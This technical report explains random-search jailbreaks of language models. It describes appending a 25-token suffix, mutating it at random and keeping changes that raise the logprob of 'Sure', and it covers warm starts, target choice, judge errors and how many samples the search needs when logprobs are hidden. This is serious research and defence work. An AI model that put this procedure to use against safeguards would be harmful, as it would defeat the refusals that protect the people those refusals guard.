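# Random-search jailbreaks of language models and their dependence on token probabilities

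## Token probabilities, refusals and what an attacker can see

A random-search jailbreak is an automated attack on a large language model trained to decline harmful requests. The attacker appends a string of tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes) to a harmful request, changes the string at random, and keeps each change that makes a compliant answer more probable. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used this procedure to defeat the refusals of many leading models of the time. It works only if the attacker can tell whether a change helped, usually by looking at the probabilities that the model computes for each token it might write. The company that runs the model may or may not share these probabilities with users.

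### From a prompt to an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

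The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same answer whenever the prompt is the same. More often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up about 44 times in 100. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities by dividing every logit by the temperature before the softmax. In the same toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59 and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while 10 leaves the four words almost level, between 0.23 and 0.27. Someone who sees only the text sees one draw for each token, so a token with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not appear.

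APIs, the interfaces through which other software calls a model, report probabilities as log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 100%, and all other logprobs are negative. Raising e to the power of the logprob gives the probability, so −0.69 is 50%, −2.30 is 10%, −4.61 is 1% and −6.91 is 0.1%. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, gives the example of a model sorting a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut into a news category. The token "Art" gets a logprob of −0.028 (97.23%), and "Sports" gets −4.278 (1.39%).

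The probability of a whole answer is a product. If P is the prompt and the answer consists of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, then

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid P)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t \mid P, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.36. With logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, the product becomes a sum. Here the sum is −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.02, and e to the power of −1.02 is again 0.36.

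Because the formula multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, any particular long answer is very improbable, even when each token is fairly likely. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of less than one in a billion. Each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it, so a different first token changes the probabilities of everything after it. The opening of an answer is therefore easier for an attacker to target than the whole, and it has an unusually large influence on the rest.

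### Refusal training and its limits

Models learn to refuse late in their training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages, in which a model first learns to predict text and then to follow instructions. In the last stage, preference alignment, it learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. In their example, which concerns a question about embezzling money, the preferred answer calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one starts to explain. Training makes the preferred kind of answer more probable and the rejected kind less so.

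Refusal training shifts probability from compliant openings to refusals, but the compliant openings remain possible because softmax never returns an exact zero. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has trained a model to decline requests for limericks. Asked for one, the model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as the first token and "Sure" a probability of 0.002. The model can still write a limerick, but it almost never starts with the opening that leads to one.

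How well refusal training resists jailbreaks depends on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse, each in three ways, and then tested them with harmful requests and existing jailbreak prompts. On one set of such prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 65.5% of the time before any of this training. Training it to imitate good answers lowered this to 34.3%, adding written reasoning to those answers lowered it to 6.7%, and preference training lowered it to 1.2%. But the preference-trained model also refused 34.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 6.0% before training. No method gave all the properties the researchers wanted, and they advise against treating any of them as a reliable defence. None of these tests involved an attacker who searches for a new input against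 the model being tested, so the low figures are weak evidence that the models would resist one.

The same paper cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who called safety training "shallow" because an attacker can bypass it by controlling only the first few tokens of the answer. Suffix attacks exploit this weakness.

In this report, a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has a slightly wider definition that covers any direct prompt meant to get round restrictions on a model's output. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that gives the model a role to play or presents the request as fiction. Others use an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the request to change how the model answers, which need not mean anything. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapSuffix* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a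 vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ forms. An attacker can't try them all, so they need some signal to guide the search.

### Judges and attack success rates

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P for which a judge, given the model's answer to P and the original harmful request, returns "yes". Their judge was GPT-4, which scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as "yes". The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge returns "yes". They used 50 requests, so each success adds two percentage points to the rate.

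Earlier judges were cruder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the practice of the time and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Gibberish and polite changes of subject both pass that test.

Language models used as judges read the answer, but they make mistakes of their own. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the job caught 97.4% of the answers that people had called harmful, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. Three general chat models acting as judges were correct in 81 to 94% of their flags, but they caught only 6 to 65% of the harmful answers. If half of the 596 answers had been harmful, the classifier would have given a success rate of about 58%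 on the same text for which the most lenient chat model gave 3 or 4%.

The judge's errors can change how attacks rank as well as their measured success rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the success rates of several attacks for the judge's false alarms, and in one comparison the attack with the best raw score ranked worst after the correction. That attack generates many answers and counts as a success if the judge flags any of them, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested small models, says that a reported rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

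Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate depends on how attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over all attempts from a rate that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the average rate is 10% and the any-of-ten rate is 65%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly, and that published comparisons often fail one of these conditions. A search that makes thousands of attempts on one request produces an any-of-N rate, so comparing its score with that of a single prompt tried once gives little evidence about which attack is better.

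### Three levels of access

The information a model returns determines what an attacker can measure. Researchers agree more on the levels of access than on their names. NIST classifies attacks that use a model's confidence scores as "black-box", together with attacks that use only the final decision, whereas *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls attacks that use logprobs "gray-box". It is clearer to name the levels after what the attacker gets: white-box, score and text-only access.

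White-box access means having the model's weights, which anyone can get if the developer has released the model for download. By running the limerick model once, the attacker learns that the probability of "Sure" is exactly 0.002, and also learns the probability of every other token. From the same run, the attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how changing each token of the prompt would affect the probability of "Sure".

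With score access, the attacker uses an API that returns text and at least some logprobs. One query can show that "Sure" has a logprob of −6.21, which is the same probability of 0.002, but the attacker gets no gradient to indicate what to change next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines its middle level of access as one that returns scores for all possible tokens. Commercial APIs have returned fewer. OpenAI's guide of December 2023, for example, allowed at most five alternatives at each position. If "Sure" ranks ninth, the attacker sees no logprob for it and learns only that it is less probable than the last token on the list.

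An attacker with text-only access sees only the sampled answer. After one query, the attacker knows that the limerick model began with "Sorry", as it does 98 times in 100, but not whether "Sure" had a probability of 0.002 or 0.00002. Much safety testing also uses text-only access. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, assumes an adversary who submits one prompt and reads one response.

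These levels cover only what the attacker can observe. NIST separately lists what the attacker may send or set. Some APIs let the user raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens (logit bias), and some let the user write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling). An API can offer either of these without revealing any token probabilities.

### Where the method came from

Random search, usually credited to Rastrigin in 1963, makes a random change, keeps it if the score improves, and repeats. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers. The attack recolours a small square at a random position in the picture and keeps the change if the classifier's score for the correct category falls relative to the highest-scoring other category. It needs only these scores, not gradients. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it used between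 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable attack of the time, and in some tests it beat attacks that used gradients. The paper also distinguished a harder case in which the attacker sees only the classifier's decision, which corresponds to seeing only a language model's text.

The goal of the search came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps in a suffix, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. Its target is a reply that opens by agreeing to the request and repeating it. The researchers chose an opening over a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers and they wanted one suffix to work for many requests. They found that a model tends to continue once it has begun to comply.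 They were wary of targeting the first token alone because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

GCG produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 test requests on the open model Vicuna-7B. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could query but not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion kept the suffix and the affirmative target but shortened the target to a single token. They also replaced the gradients with random search, so anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can run the attack.

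Nasr and colleagues note that GCG optimises a 20-token suffix over 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, and that skilled people routinely outdo automated attacks of this kind. In 2025 they tested 12 published defences with stronger methods, including reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model proposes the changes, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text over those that rely on gradients.

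A company that runs a model behind an API can choose whether to return logprobs. OpenAI's guide lists several legitimate uses for them, such as flagging uncertain classifications for human review and deciding when to suggest the next word to someone typing. A random search also uses them to score candidate prompts. Where an API returned no logprobs, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion could not run the search and got their jailbreaks by other means.

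## How random search raises the probability of a compliant opening

With logprobs to read, the attack needs little machinery. Andriushchenko and colleagues put the harmful request inside a hand-written prompt, which they adapted to each model but not to each request, and added a suffix of 25 tokens. The search changes only the suffix, and it repeats the same few steps:

1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
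2. Send the changed prompt to the model and read the logprob of the target token, usually "Sure", at the first position of the answer.
3. Keep the change if the logprob rose. Otherwise go back to the previous suffix.
4. Stop when a judge rules that the model has complied, or after 10,000 rounds.

*Claudini* (2026), a study that reimplemented 33 published attacks, including this one, reports that GPT-4 decided when to end a search early and also judged the final answers.

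Let x be the prompt without the suffix, sₖ the suffix after k rounds, s′ a randomly changed copy of it and y* the target token. The score of a suffix is the logprob of the target token:

$$J(s)=\log p(y^{*}\mid x,s)$$

and the acceptance rule is

$$s_{k+1}=\begin{cases}s' & \text{if } J(s')>J(s_k)\\ s_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule uses only the sign of the change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. It also needs only one token's probability from the model in each round.

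The choice of target token seems to matter little as long as it fits the prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried "exactly" and "certainly" and saw no improvement over "Sure". One model needed a different prompt, which led it to begin its response with "Step", so they targeted that word instead.

### Why the first token can stand in for the answer

The attacker wants a whole harmful answer but measures only its first token. To see why this can work, split the probability of an answer h₁…hₙ to a prompt P into two factors:

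$$p(h_1,\dots,h_n\mid P)=p(h_1\mid P)\times p(h_2,\dots,h_n\mid P,h_1)$$

Refusal training can make this product small by shrinking either factor. If it shrinks only the first, the model is still likely to produce the harmful continuation after a compliant opening. The limerick model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.002. If it writes a limerick nine times in ten after "Sure", the chance of getting a limerick this way is 0.0018. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 raises that chance to 0.45, even if the second factor stays the same.

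The main evidence that real models resemble this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the versions of Llama-2-7B before and after safety training, and did the same for Gemma-7B. They gave each version 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed at each position in the answer. The difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

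The researchers then changed the openings directly. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. This rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", so a refusing opening was enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The safety-trained chat version gave almost no harmful answers by itself, but 42.1% of its answers were harmful when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 51.5% when they supplied ten.

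These figures support using the opening as a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what the attacker wants), but even with 40 harmful tokens supplied, the rate was only 57.0%. The evidence for a one-token target is also indirect, because the first tokens of an actual harmful answer constrain the rest of the output more than the single word "Sure" does.

A further experiment links suffix attacks more closely to this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After this training, supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer worked only 2.8% of the time. The success rate of GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on the GCG test set, even though the training examples contained no adversarial suffixes.

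*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training mainly changes the opening of a response. People who decline a request usually do so at the start, so the training examples do too. Developers penalise large departures from the original model to keep it useful, which favours a small change in one place. Early tokens also influence the ones that follow, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole answer.

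Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the mathematics of training. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training tends to continue it, and training changes little where the model already predicts the right token. In ordinary training on example answers, the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. An opening word with a probability of 0.05 therefore gets 95 times the push of a later word with a probability of 0.99. In two Llama models, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. It stayed well below the near-certainty that their theorem assumes, and they present the measurement as support for a weaker version of the claim.

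An answer's opening does not always have this much influence on the rest. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma4-31B-it, an open model, to begin its answers to school mathematics problems with words it would almost never choose, and its accuracy hardly changed. The first token matters so much to a jailbreak because refusal training has made it the point where refusals and compliant answers diverge.

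### What a continuous score adds

A search could also do without the score and check only whether the model has complied after each change. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used such an attack as a baseline. Each round, the attack replaces all ten tokens of a suffix with random ones and checks whether the model makes a mistake. The attacker learns almost nothing from a failed round about what to try next.

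Someone opening a combination lock with three dials of 100 settings each may have to try all million combinations if they learn only whether the lock has opened. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, they need at most 300 tries. Logprobs can give random search similar feedback, though less cleanly, because the effect of one token in a suffix depends on its neighbours. A logprob can still show when a change brings the model slightly closer to complying, so the search can keep that change and build on it.

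A toy run with invented numbers shows how much of this progress is invisible in the text. Take a stricter version of the limerick model, which gives "Sure" a logprob of −9.2 when someone asks for a limerick and adds a random suffix. The search tries five changes:

| Suffix | Logprob of "Sure" | Probability | Decision | Average number of answers in 100 that open with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
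| Start | −9.2 | 0.010% | – | 0.01 |
| Change 1 | −8.5 | 0.020% | keep | 0.02 |
| Change 2 | −9.9 | 0.005% | reject | 0.005 |
| Change 3 | −6.9 | 0.10% | keep | 0.1 |
| Change 4 | −2.3 | 10% | keep | 10 |
| Change 5 | −0.7 | 50% | keep | 50 |

The first change doubles the probability of "Sure", from about one in 9,900 to one in 4,900. The second lowers it to half its starting value. Someone reading the answers would see no difference after either change, because the model still begins with "Sorry" practically every time. The logprob shows the drop, so the search returns to the suffix with a logprob of −8.5 and makes the third change from there.

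By the third change, the probability is ten times what it was at the start, but a reader would still expect only about one answer in 1,000 to start with "Sure". The fourth change is the first to make a noticeable difference to the text. With greedy decoding, the difference appears later, when "Sure" becomes the most probable token. At a log-probability of −2.3, the answer still starts with "Sorry" if "Sorry" holds most of the remaining 90%. At −0.7, "Sure" has 49.7%, which puts it ahead of "Sorry" if other openings together have at least 0.7%. An attacker who sees only text can try to estimate these probabilities by asking for many answers, but smaller probabilities require more answers.

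A real search usually takes many more steps than this, and a single change usually raises the logprob by less than the jump from −6.9 to −2.3 shown here. But the low starting point is realistic. On the mathematics problems, Gemma4-31B-it assigned its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely 0.000000322, which is a logprob of −14.9.

### Restarts and warm starts

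Because the rule accepts only improvements, the search can get stuck at a suffix that no small change improves, even though a quite different suffix would score much better. The simplest remedy is to start again, since different random choices may lead to a better suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten restarts for each request, but in most cases they needed only one.

A warm start is a more effective remedy. The attacker first runs the search on a request that the model declines less firmly, then uses the successful suffix as the starting point for a harder one. This works when the suffix also makes the model more likely to comply with other requests. In the limerick case, a suffix found for a poem about a cat might give "Sure" a logprob of −4 on a request for a poem about a politician. The second search would then start at −4 instead of −9.2 and skip the long stretch in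 which the output text shows no progress. Sometimes the old suffix already works on the new request, so no second search is needed.

With warm starts, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 rounds, and fewer than 10% took as many as 4,000. The technique substantially raised success rates on some open models.

The search for a long suffix can also start from a shorter one that has already been optimized. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) used a gradient-based search to find a 20-token suffix, repeated that suffix two to five times, and continued the search from the result. It found that the short suffixes made good starting points for the long ones.

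### Where the target token misleads the search

A higher logprob for "Sure" makes a harmful answer more likely only if the model goes on to comply. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) calls the usual target "inconsistent" because improving the score does not reliably improve the attack. In one example, GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B start with the full target phrase more than 60% of the time. This was close to ideal by the attack's own measure, but the model then wrote something harmless. Replacing the fixed phrase with a score for how harmful the model's sampled answers were roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B.

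Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. The older Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but tended to open with the target words and then give an answer that was incomplete, off the point or sarcastic. As the attack's score improved, outright refusals became rarer but inadequate answers like these became more common, so more than 80% of attacks failed even at the best scores. Writing the target phrase into the model's answer, which is equivalent to a perfect score, also left the failure rate high. Automated judges missed many of these failures. They put the success rate on Gemma-2 at up to nearly 40%, when the true figure was about 10%.

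These attacks targeted a phrase of several words, and a single token determines even less of the answer. Zou and colleagues had warned that a suffix could make the model say "Sure" by changing the subject. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this with very long suffixes of about 60 tokens, where the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. When they compared suffix lengths on Gemma-7B with 1,000 rounds each, the 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate, even though their average logprob was not the worst.

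Long suffixes are also harder to optimise. Beyond a certain length, the average logprob of "Sure" fell, even though more tokens give the search more freedom. Very short suffixes did badly too, and 25 tokens was about the best length.

A fixed target word can also be a poor fit for the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that Llama-3 usually starts a helpful answer with "Here", so part of a search for "Sure" goes into forcing an unnatural word. When they chose openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. The low rate came largely from the choice of target, so a failed search for "Sure" is weak evidence that a model is safe.

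The first token can also be a poor guide to the full answer in harmless settings. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by checking which letter the model makes most probable as its first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this letter with what instruction-trained models wrote and found that it predicted the written answer badly. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), researchers optimised suffixes to make a model repeat a planted fact. When the target was the fact followed by "because", the model sometimes stated the fact and then argued against it, and this happened more often for items with better scores. A target that ended the answer right after the fact left no room for this. A jailbreak can't use this fix, because the attacker needs the answer to continue.

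In future models, the decision to comply or refuse may also come after the first token. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of the training over the whole assessment. Raising the probability of one opening word should achieve much less against such a model, though an attacker could try to target the later decision instead.

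### The cost compared with gradient methods

Each round of random search needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the model on the prompt. GCG also needs a backward pass to compute gradients, but most of its computation goes to testing candidate suffixes. *Claudini* estimates that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes four. At GCG's standard settings, each step uses one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients, then 512 forward passes to test candidates. A GCG step therefore takes 1,030 operations per parameter for each token, six of them for the gradients, while a round of random search takes two.

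By this count, a full GCG run of 500 steps takes as much computation as about 257,000 rounds of random search, while one random search stops after at most 10,000. The difference in running time is smaller, because GCG can test its 512 candidates at the same time, whereas random search must run its rounds one after another. On one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 4,000 rounds against Llama-3-8B in 20.9 minutes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports that GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 gigabytes of memory on the same kind of processor, though against a different model. Leaving out the gradients therefore saves little arithmetic, but it saves memory and, more importantly, removes the need for the weights.

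Random search is nevertheless a weak optimiser in general. *Claudini* gave each attack the same amount of computation to force five models to write ten random tokens. The average loss (lower is better) was 4.43 for GCG and 12.33 for random search, which ranked near the bottom. The test removed everything that makes jailbreaking easier, including the single-token target, the hand-written prompt and the warm start, and *Claudini* cautions that a low rank there does not mean a method is weak at jailbreaking. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared jailbreaks on safety-trained models and found that random search and GCG were the two most successful. Together, these results suggest that random search does well at jailbreaking because the task is easy, since it only has to make one token more probable, often from a good starting point.

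Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into the same weakness in a competition to find secret triggers, between five and 15 tokens long, that the organisers had planted in Llama-2 models. They searched only for five-token triggers, which gave them the best results. With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² such triggers, and plain random search was too inefficient. They compared the models' weights to see which tokens the planting had affected, which cut the candidates to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the five models, or fewer than a billion five-token combinations each. They won the competition by using random search with these shorter lists.

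## What the search loses when only sampled text is returned

In each round, random search needs the logprob of the target token, which an API that returns only text doesn't supply. The attacker can still send each changed suffix and read the answer, but how much the answers reveal about that probability depends on how the API picks its tokens.

### Greedy decoding

With greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the model opens with "Sure" only if "Sure" is the most probable first token. The text-only counterpart of the score J(s) therefore has just two values:

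$$G(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(y^{*}\mid x,s)>p(y\mid x,s)\text{ for every other token } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

G stays at 0 while the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.01% to 10%, and it jumps to 1 when "Sure" becomes the most likely token. If the model's refusals can begin with several different tokens, "Sure" might become the most likely token at a probability of only 30%.

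Below the jump, both scores in every comparison are 0, so the search rejects every change and keeps its starting suffix. In the toy run with the limerick model, it would reject the three changes that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.01% to 10%. The search could progress only if a single change to the starting suffix raised the logprob from −9.2 to about −0.7, which is a probability of about 50%.

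Accepting changes that leave the score tied doesn't help, because the search would then keep a change that halved the probability of "Sure" as readily as one that doubled it, and would wander at random through more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes. The wording of the refusal may vary between suffixes, but it doesn't directly show whether the probability of "Sure" has risen from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

### Estimating the probability from samples

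If the API samples at a temperature of 1, the model opens with "Sure" as often as its probability dictates, and the attacker can send the same prompt many times and count. The chance of seeing a token of probability p at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If "Sure" has a probability of 0.0001, an attacker needs to sample about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An attacker who has read 1,000 answers without a "Sure" can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its probability is below about 0.003.

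Comparing two suffixes takes more. Suppose the current suffix gives "Sure" a probability of p and a change doubles it to 2p. The attacker collects n answers for each suffix and compares the counts. They accept a 5% risk of seeing an improvement where there is none, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives

$$n\approx(1.645+0.842)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)+2p(1-2p)}{p^2}=6.18\left(\frac{3}{p}-5\right)$$

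where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Probability of "Sure" with the current suffix | Answers needed to see "Sure" once (95% confidence) | Answers per suffix to detect a doubling | Answers to test 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 185,000 | 185 million |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 18,500 | 18.5 million |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,800 | 1.8 million |
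| 0.1 | 29 | 155 | 155,000 |

With score access, one query shows that the logprob rose from −9.21 to −8.52, provided the target token is among those the API returns. Testing 1,000 changes then takes 1,000 queries, whatever the token's probability. The last column assumes that the attacker reuses the answers collected for the current suffix, so each change needs only one new batch.

A warm start narrows the gap between searching with sampled text and searching with token probabilities. If an existing suffix already gives "Sure" a logprob of −4, or a probability of about 0.018, detecting a doubling of that probability takes about 980 answers per suffix. A search of 200 rounds would need almost 200,000 answers at that rate, but fewer if the probability rises during the search.

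Most useful changes are smaller than a doubling, so the table understates how many answers an attacker would usually need. Detecting a 10% improvement takes about 13 million answers per suffix at a probability of 0.0001, and about 11,600 at 0.1. But an attacker who knew the current suffix's probability exactly would need about 80,000 answers to detect a doubling at 0.0001, instead of 185,000. Stopping early when the counts already look decisive would reduce the number somewhat further.

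No statistical test avoids the need for many samples when the event being measured is rare. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) studies how many samples it takes to tell which of two known distributions produced them. If both are equally likely beforehand and a single sample is weak evidence, the number is proportional to log(1/δ)/h². Here δ is the permitted probability of error and h² is the Hellinger divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If an answer opens with "Sure" with small probability p under one prompt and 2p under another, h² is about 0.086p, so any test that looks only at whether the answer opens that way needs a number of answers that grows like 1/p.

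Searching by sampling makes sense only for an attacker who wants a suffix that works reliably or carries over to other requests. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.0001 as the opening word, about 18 of the 185,000 answers collected for the unimproved suffix would begin with it. If the model usually complies after that opening, an attacker who wants one harmful answer would get it long before finishing the first comparison, probably within 30,000 repetitions of the same prompt.

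### Settings that hide rare tokens

Many APIs use nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a threshold. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, describe a threshold of about 0.95 and a temperature of about 0.7 as the usual defaults.

In the first version of the limerick model, "Sorry" has a probability of 0.98, which exceeds the 0.95 threshold by itself, so the API never returns "Sure", however many answers the attacker requests. The 3/p rule no longer applies because the probability of "Sure" after truncation is zero. The search's score stays flat, as with greedy decoding, until the probability of "Sorry" falls below 0.95.

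A temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer without removing them. If the model chooses between only "Sorry" and "Sure", and "Sure" has a probability of 0.0001, a temperature of 0.7 lowers this to about 0.000002. A 95% chance of seeing "Sure" at least once would then take more than 1.5 million answers. Where users can raise the temperature above 1, rare tokens appear more often, but these include thousands of tokens unrelated to compliance.

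### Where rough estimates are good enough

All these calculations concern one signal, whether the answer opens with the target token. An attacker may find another signal in the text, as happened in some attacks on deployed APIs, so the calculations don't prove that withholding logprobs stops a search. Rough estimates from sampled text also work well for some other tasks.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model derives from another. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier, so a developer who knows the order of the training data can check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to the later examples. To simulate an API without logprobs, the researchers gave the open model OLMo-7B three million 16-token fragments of its training data and checked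 how often it wrote the correct next token.

With one sample per fragment, every estimate is either 0 or 1. Yet their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the ranking of the true logprobs, rising to 0.85 with four samples and 0.92 with 16. One sample per fragment was enough to detect the link between the training order and the model, with a p-value of 0.00016 (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no link). More samples didn't steadily strengthen the result, since 16 gave a slightly higher p-value than four.

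The method tolerates bad estimates because it uses only the overall trend across three million fragments, where individual errors largely cancel out. Random search, by contrast, has to decide about one suffix at a time. If two suffixes produced "Sure" with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0002, and each were judged by a single answer, then in 99.97% of comparisons neither answer would contain "Sure".

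People who monitor APIs for unannounced model changes face a problem closer to the attacker's. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis test of whether the model has changed, which an ordinary user must run cheaply from the first output token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues averaged the logprobs of a single output token and could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Their test was more sensitive than existing methods and cost a thousandth as much. The tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of logprobs, but it illustrates how much one token's logprob can reveal.

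Chauvin and colleagues also found that logprobs usually vary slightly between identical requests, so even an attacker who can see them may need several queries to confirm a very small improvement. Doubling a token's probability raises its logprob by 0.69, which should be much easier to detect.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to put the value of such information on a common scale. They call whatever the API returns for a query the signal, Z, and whatever the attacker wants to find out the target, T. For a jailbreak, T is whether the attack succeeds. The mutual information I(Z;T) measures how much seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a reply that leaves the attacker as uncertain as before leaks zero bits. They claim that an attacker who tolerates a failure probability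 of ε needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. Doubling the leak would halve this minimum.

The experiments tested the idea on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two Llama 4 models. The four disclosure settings gave the attacker the answer alone, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, the answer with logits, or all three. Besides jailbreaks, the experiments included attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions and to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation API, an automated content filter, flagged the answer as harmful in any category.

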